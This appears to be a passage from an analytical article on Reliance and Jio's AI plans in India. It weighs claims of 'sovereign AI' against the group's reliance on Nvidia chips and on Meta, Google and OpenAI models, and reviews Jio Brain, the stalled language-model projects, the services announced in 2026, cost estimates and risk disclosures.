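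The "therefore" is slightly odd, because a country that objects to renting wants ownership, and a lower price doesn't provide it. Under this plan, most Indians would still rent their AI, but from Reliance instead of an American company. That might well be better for India, since more of the profit would stay there and Reliance is subject to Indian courts. But Reliance could deliver either cheap AI or Indian ownership without the other.

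In June he went further, telling Reliance Industries shareholders that India must become *atma nirbhar* (self-reliant) in critical technologies and that self-sufficiency in energy and AI "must become our national missions". He said India should create AI, not merely consume what others create. Taken literally, this goal would require India to develop leading AI models and eventually its own chips.

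Akash Ambani set an easier standard at the same meeting. He said no company could build the future alone, so the right path was to combine the best global technology with Indian infrastructure, execution and knowledge of each industry, under "India-first governance". By that standard, Reliance succeeds if an Indian company can run a good model in an Indian data centre, under Indian rules, and move it elsewhere if it wants to. Reliance could meet this standard within a year or two using Llama and Nvidia's chips.

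Father and son probably don't disagree. Mukesh Ambani used the phrase "India-first governance" himself when he announced Reliance Intelligence to Reliance Industries shareholders in August 2025. In February he also said that the contest had moved from who has the best model to who can build the strongest ecosystem, which doesn't imply making everything in India. They seem to aspire to self-sufficiency but plan to use the mixture Akash Ambani described. Neither explained what "India-first governance" would require of a supplier, so it's hard to say what would violate it.

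Akash Ambani was clearer about satellites than about chips. Jio would lease capacity from foreign operators at first, while working towards a "sovereign" constellation of its own, which it was still evaluating. He did not announce a similar second stage for chips.

### Who supplies each layer

| Layer | Owner or supplier |
|---|---|
| Power | Reliance's solar farms, once they are running; other sources until then |
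| Land and data centres | Reliance, though ownership of Google's dedicated cloud region is undisclosed |
| Chips | Nvidia, and possibly Google |
| Models | Meta, Google and OpenAI; Jio has not named a large model of its own |
| Applications | Mostly Jio and other Reliance companies |
| Data | Depends on the service: Google handles Gemini conversations, for example |

Reliance's strongest claim to sovereignty is in power and land, at the bottom of the table's physical stack. Even there, Mukesh Ambani overstated what was available in February when he spoke of up to 10 gigawatts of "ready" surplus green power from Kutch and Andhra Pradesh. Eight months later, the group's energy spokesman would not confirm that the first solar panel at Kutch had been installed. But once the solar farms and batteries are running, no foreign company can easily cut off the electricity.

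Chips are the least Indian part of Reliance's AI project. Business Today's *Reliance Intelligence is building a sovereign AI backbone in Jamnagar* (2026) reported that Akash Ambani calls Jamnagar India's "sovereign AI backbone". But Nvidia designs its GPUs in the United States and has them made mainly in Taiwan, and the US government can restrict their export. In January 2025 the Biden administration issued a rule that would have capped sales of advanced chips to many countries, including India. The Trump administration dropped the rule in May, before companies had to comply, but a later administration could impose a similar cap.

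Mukesh Ambani promises "data residency", which means keeping data on computers in India, but this doesn't settle who controls the data. American law can compel American cloud companies to hand over data they control, even when they store it abroad. A hospital's records would therefore be better protected from a foreign court on machines that Reliance runs in India than on machines that Google runs there, though neither arrangement would protect the hospital from misuse by Reliance.

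### Jio Brain

The best documented of Jio's own AI systems is Jio Brain, a platform for adding machine learning to phone networks and other companies' software. Aayush Bhatnagar, a senior vice-president at Jio, announced it on LinkedIn in late January 2024. According to Business Today (2024), he said hundreds of engineers had worked on it for two years.

In a phone network, a platform like this typically learns from each mast's readings, such as the number of connected phones, the signal strength and the share of dropped calls. If a model predicts that the masts around a cricket ground will be overloaded when the match ends, automation software can move some phones to neighbouring masts before the crowd leaves, and later turn off spare radio equipment to save electricity. Jio had connected Jio Brain to its network automation software by the launch, according to TelecomTV's *Jio Platforms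 unveils its 'JioBrain' AI platform*.

Jio Brain offers other businesses more than 500 APIs, which developers could use to add translation, speech recognition or code generation to an app without building those functions themselves. Customers can also use their own models on the platform. Jio designed it to run on any maker's GPUs and in any cloud, which would make it easier to switch from Nvidia, although the main alternatives are also American.

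One service on offer was "LLM-as-a-service", meaning rented access to a large language model. A company can build such a service entirely on a model it has downloaded, so the offer doesn't show that Jio had trained its own.

Decent evidence suggests that Jio uses the platform itself. In the June 2026 draft prospectus, Jio described it as a working tool for network automation and customer engagement, and Akash Ambani told shareholders that AI was already making the network more efficient. An operator with 524 million customers would be unlikely to do without such automation. But neither account included a measurement, such as outages avoided or electricity saved.

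There is much less evidence of outside customers. TelecomTV named none at the launch, and Akash Ambani didn't mention Jio Brain when he presented Reliance Intelligence in June 2026. Reliance Industries' *Jio Factsheet 2025* (2025) lists an industry award for Jio Brain, but an award is weak evidence of use.

Jio's engineers have built other substantial systems, including the core software of its 5G network and a 3D model of India's buildings for planning broadband installations. This work makes Jio a credible builder of AI applications, but training a leading language model takes different skills and far more computing power.

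### The missing language model

In September 2023, Nvidia and Reliance promised a language model for India's languages. The business school IMD describes the partnership as a Jio-led effort to develop "India-specific AI models".

That December, Akash Ambani said Jio was working with the Indian Institute of Technology (IIT) Bombay on a programme called Bharat GPT. In February 2024 a group of universities backed by Reliance previewed Hanooman, a family of models meant to work in 11 Indian languages.

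Neither Ambani mentioned the Nvidia model, Bharat GPT or Hanooman when presenting Reliance Intelligence to shareholders in 2025 and 2026. Those presentations would have been the natural time to show a successful model from any of these projects. Most likely, the work stalled or better open models overtook it. In February 2026, Mukesh Ambani still named the IITs and the Indian Institute of Science as future partners, but he did not name a particular project.

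Akash Ambani now says that Jio is building AI "natively in Indian languages", unlike global platforms that "build in English and translate later". That contrast is out of date, because the leading foreign models learn from text in many languages at once and can answer in Hindi or Tamil without a separate translation step. They are often weaker in languages with less written material online, so Jio could still do better, particularly with speech and dialects. Jio would have to publish test results to show this, and Akash Ambani gave none for the 22 languages he promised to cover.

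### What Reliance announced in 2026

Reliance Industries shareholders heard about a long list of AI services in June. Their status at that meeting was as follows.

| Service | What it is for | Status in June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| JioBharatIQ | General assistant | No launch date |
| AI Vyapar | Help for small merchants | No launch date |
| JioHealthIQ | Healthcare support for families | No launch date |
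| JioLearnIQ | Lessons in the student's own language | No launch date |
| JioKrishiIQ | Advice on crops, weather and farm income | No launch date |
| Jio Call Agent | Help during phone calls | Due "later this year" |
| MyJio agent | Spoken requests to Jio's customer app | In development |
| Jio TeleFrame | Agents for the home | Announced, no launch date |
| JioHotstar search | Finding programmes by conversation | Launched |

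The JioHotstar search is the only service with a named model, OpenAI's ChatGPT. Akash Ambani didn't say which models would run the others. They could use Llama, Gemini, a model Jio has trained or a mixture, and the choice will largely decide how Indian these services are.

Jio Call Agent is the most original of them. VOI's *Indian conglomerate Mukesh Ambani wants AI to enter phones, apps*, an Indonesian report based on TechCrunch's coverage of the meeting, singled it out as the most striking. A customer says "Hey Jio" during a call and the agent joins. It can tell up to ten speakers apart, transcribe what they say and send everyone a summary. It can also order a taxi during the call. Because the agent works inside the network, customers don't need to install an app, which could matter a lot to people who rarely use apps.

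TelecomTalk reports that the agent will be free and will arrive through a network upgrade by the end of 2026. It also presents Jamnagar as the way to keep the data processing in India. But the first capacity there isn't due until 2027, so if the agent launches on time, Jio will have to run it elsewhere at first.

Businesses may hesitate to use Jio CallAgent on sensitive calls. TechRepublic's *Mukesh Ambani's Reliance AI Roadmap Puts Jio CallAgent Inside the Network* (2026) notes that the plan raises compliance questions for them. Akash Ambani said the agent would join only "with your consent", but he was addressing the customer who summons it. The other people on the call need to be asked too, particularly if the agent transcribes them.

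### Does local hosting give India control?

The main criticism of the Ambanis' claim is that running foreign models on foreign chips shifts India's dependence on other countries without ending it. Reliance's refinery at Jamnagar turns mostly imported crude into fuel, which has made Reliance rich and given India a world-class industry, yet Mukesh Ambani still lists energy self-sufficiency as something India has to achieve. If refining imported oil doesn't make India self-sufficient in energy, it's hard to see why processing requests with imported chips and models would make it self-sufficient in AI.

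The best reply is that control over a model matters more than its origin. In July 2025 Microsoft cut off email and other services to Nayara Energy, an Indian refiner part-owned by Russia's Rosneft, after the European Union sanctioned the refiner. Microsoft restored them after Nayara went to court in Delhi. A supplier can't cut off a model this way if the customer holds the weights and runs them on its own machines. Akash Ambani made a version of this argument to Reliance Industries shareholders, promising businesses that host within India "full model transparency and portability".

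The reply works well for Llama. An Indian bank could keep using its copy even if Meta left the country, and move it from Reliance's data centre to a competitor's. "Full transparency" is too strong, since Meta publishes the weights but not all of its training data. The reply mostly fails for Gemini and ChatGPT, because their owners keep the weights and can change or withdraw the service.

Chips fall somewhere in between. GPUs already installed at Jamnagar would keep working after an export ban, but Reliance couldn't expand or easily replace them. India would have perhaps five years before they became badly outdated. Owning them doesn't make India self-sufficient, but it is more secure than renting from abroad, where access could end in a day.

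Before Reliance Intelligence existed, Indian technologists were already arguing about how far India should go in building its own AI models. Nandan Nilekani, a co-founder of Infosys, said in October 2024 that India should leave the biggest models to Silicon Valley and concentrate on smaller ones and on useful applications. Aravind Srinivas, the Indian-born chief executive of Perplexity, objected in January 2025 that Indians also needed to learn to train models. Reliance's plan is close to Nilekani's advice, though neither man was commenting on it.

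Nilekani's approach makes commercial sense for Reliance, because a company that starts years behind would probably waste a lot of money trying to catch up at the frontier. But Srinivas has the better argument about sovereignty. A country can rely on open models only while somebody keeps releasing good ones, and Meta has already put its main effort into a proprietary model. If good open models stopped coming out, a country with people who can train models could build its own.

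### Can AI become as cheap as data?

Figures from Jio Platforms show that mobile data keeps getting cheaper. Between the March quarters of 2025 and 2026, the average customer's monthly use rose by 26%, from 33.6 to 42.3 gigabytes. Monthly revenue per customer rose by only 4%, from Rs 206 to Rs 214, so revenue per gigabyte fell by about 18%. Jio could afford this because it had already paid for most of the masts, fibre and spectrum, and extra traffic costs little until the network is full.

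Every AI answer uses GPU time, so once the GPUs are busy, 26% more requests need roughly 26% more GPU time.

Still, a basic service for everyone looks affordable. At the price per gigawatt that Nvidia's Jensen Huang has given, equipment for the planned 120 megawatts would cost $6 billion to $7.2 billion. Spread over five years and all 524 million Jio customers, that is about Rs 18 to Rs 22 each per month, or 8% to 9% of Jio's revenue per customer. This excludes electricity, staff and interest.

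For that money, each customer would get about 33 seconds a day of one H100-equivalent. That might be enough for dozens of short written answers from a modest model that serves many people at once. Video, long conversations and agents that work on a task for several minutes would use up the time much faster. Demand also peaks at certain hours, so some of the capacity would sit idle at night.

Competition is a bigger problem for the analogy. When Jio launched in 2016, it could undercut rivals that charged a lot for data. In AI, Jio's own customers already get Gemini free, and OpenAI began offering Indians a free year of ChatGPT Go in November 2025, so Reliance can't win users by charging less. It has more room to undercut rivals for businesses that pay per request, provided it can keep its GPUs busy.

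Better chips and models will also cut the cost of an AI answer, but Reliance's rivals will get most of those savings too. AI of a given quality will probably be much cheaper in India by 2030 whatever Reliance does, so a fairer test of the Ambanis' promise is whether Reliance charges less than foreign suppliers for the same quality.

### Jobs and risks

Mukesh Ambani said in February that Reliance would "prove that AI does not take away jobs" and would create skilled work instead. Evidence for this would have to come from the jobs that AI can do, not from the group's total headcount. He told Reliance Industries shareholders in 2025 that its workforce of nearly 680,000 would pass a million within a few years, but the total includes what he called "non-conventional" workers, and Reliance was opening more than 2,600 shops a year. It could hire thousands of shop assistants while the MyJio agent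 replaced call-centre staff.

Jio was more cautious when it addressed investors. Outlook Money's *Straight Out Of Science Fiction* (2026) quotes a warning in the June draft prospectus that flawed training data could lead to "inaccurate or biased outputs" and harm Jio's operations, customers or standing with regulators. A bad prediction by Jio Brain could send capacity to the wrong place, and automation could repeat the mistake across many masts before an engineer noticed. But none of the ten main internal risks that Jio Platforms summarised for investors was specific to AI, and the closest were network disruption, obsolete technology and cyberattacks.

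The draft also covers deepfakes. Indian rules introduced in 2026 require online platforms to detect and label AI-generated content. Outlook Money reports that Jio could face legal liability if its media apps fail to do so. Other parts of the group make such content. In 2025 the streaming service JioHotstar demonstrated a tool that clones actors' voices and matches their lip movements to a new language.

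Jio announced some sensible controls at the June shareholders' meeting. The MyJio agent will act only with the customer's consent, log every action and ask for confirmation before any payment. These controls should limit what the agent does by mistake, but they won't stop an assistant from recommending the wrong dose to a patient or the wrong pesticide to a farmer.

Akash Ambani presented no safety policy or model evaluations for Reliance Intelligence's services at that meeting. For JioHealthIQ and JioKrishiIQ, the most useful evidence would be error rates checked by doctors and agronomists in each of the 22 languages, since a model that is safe in Hindi may be much less reliable in Santali.
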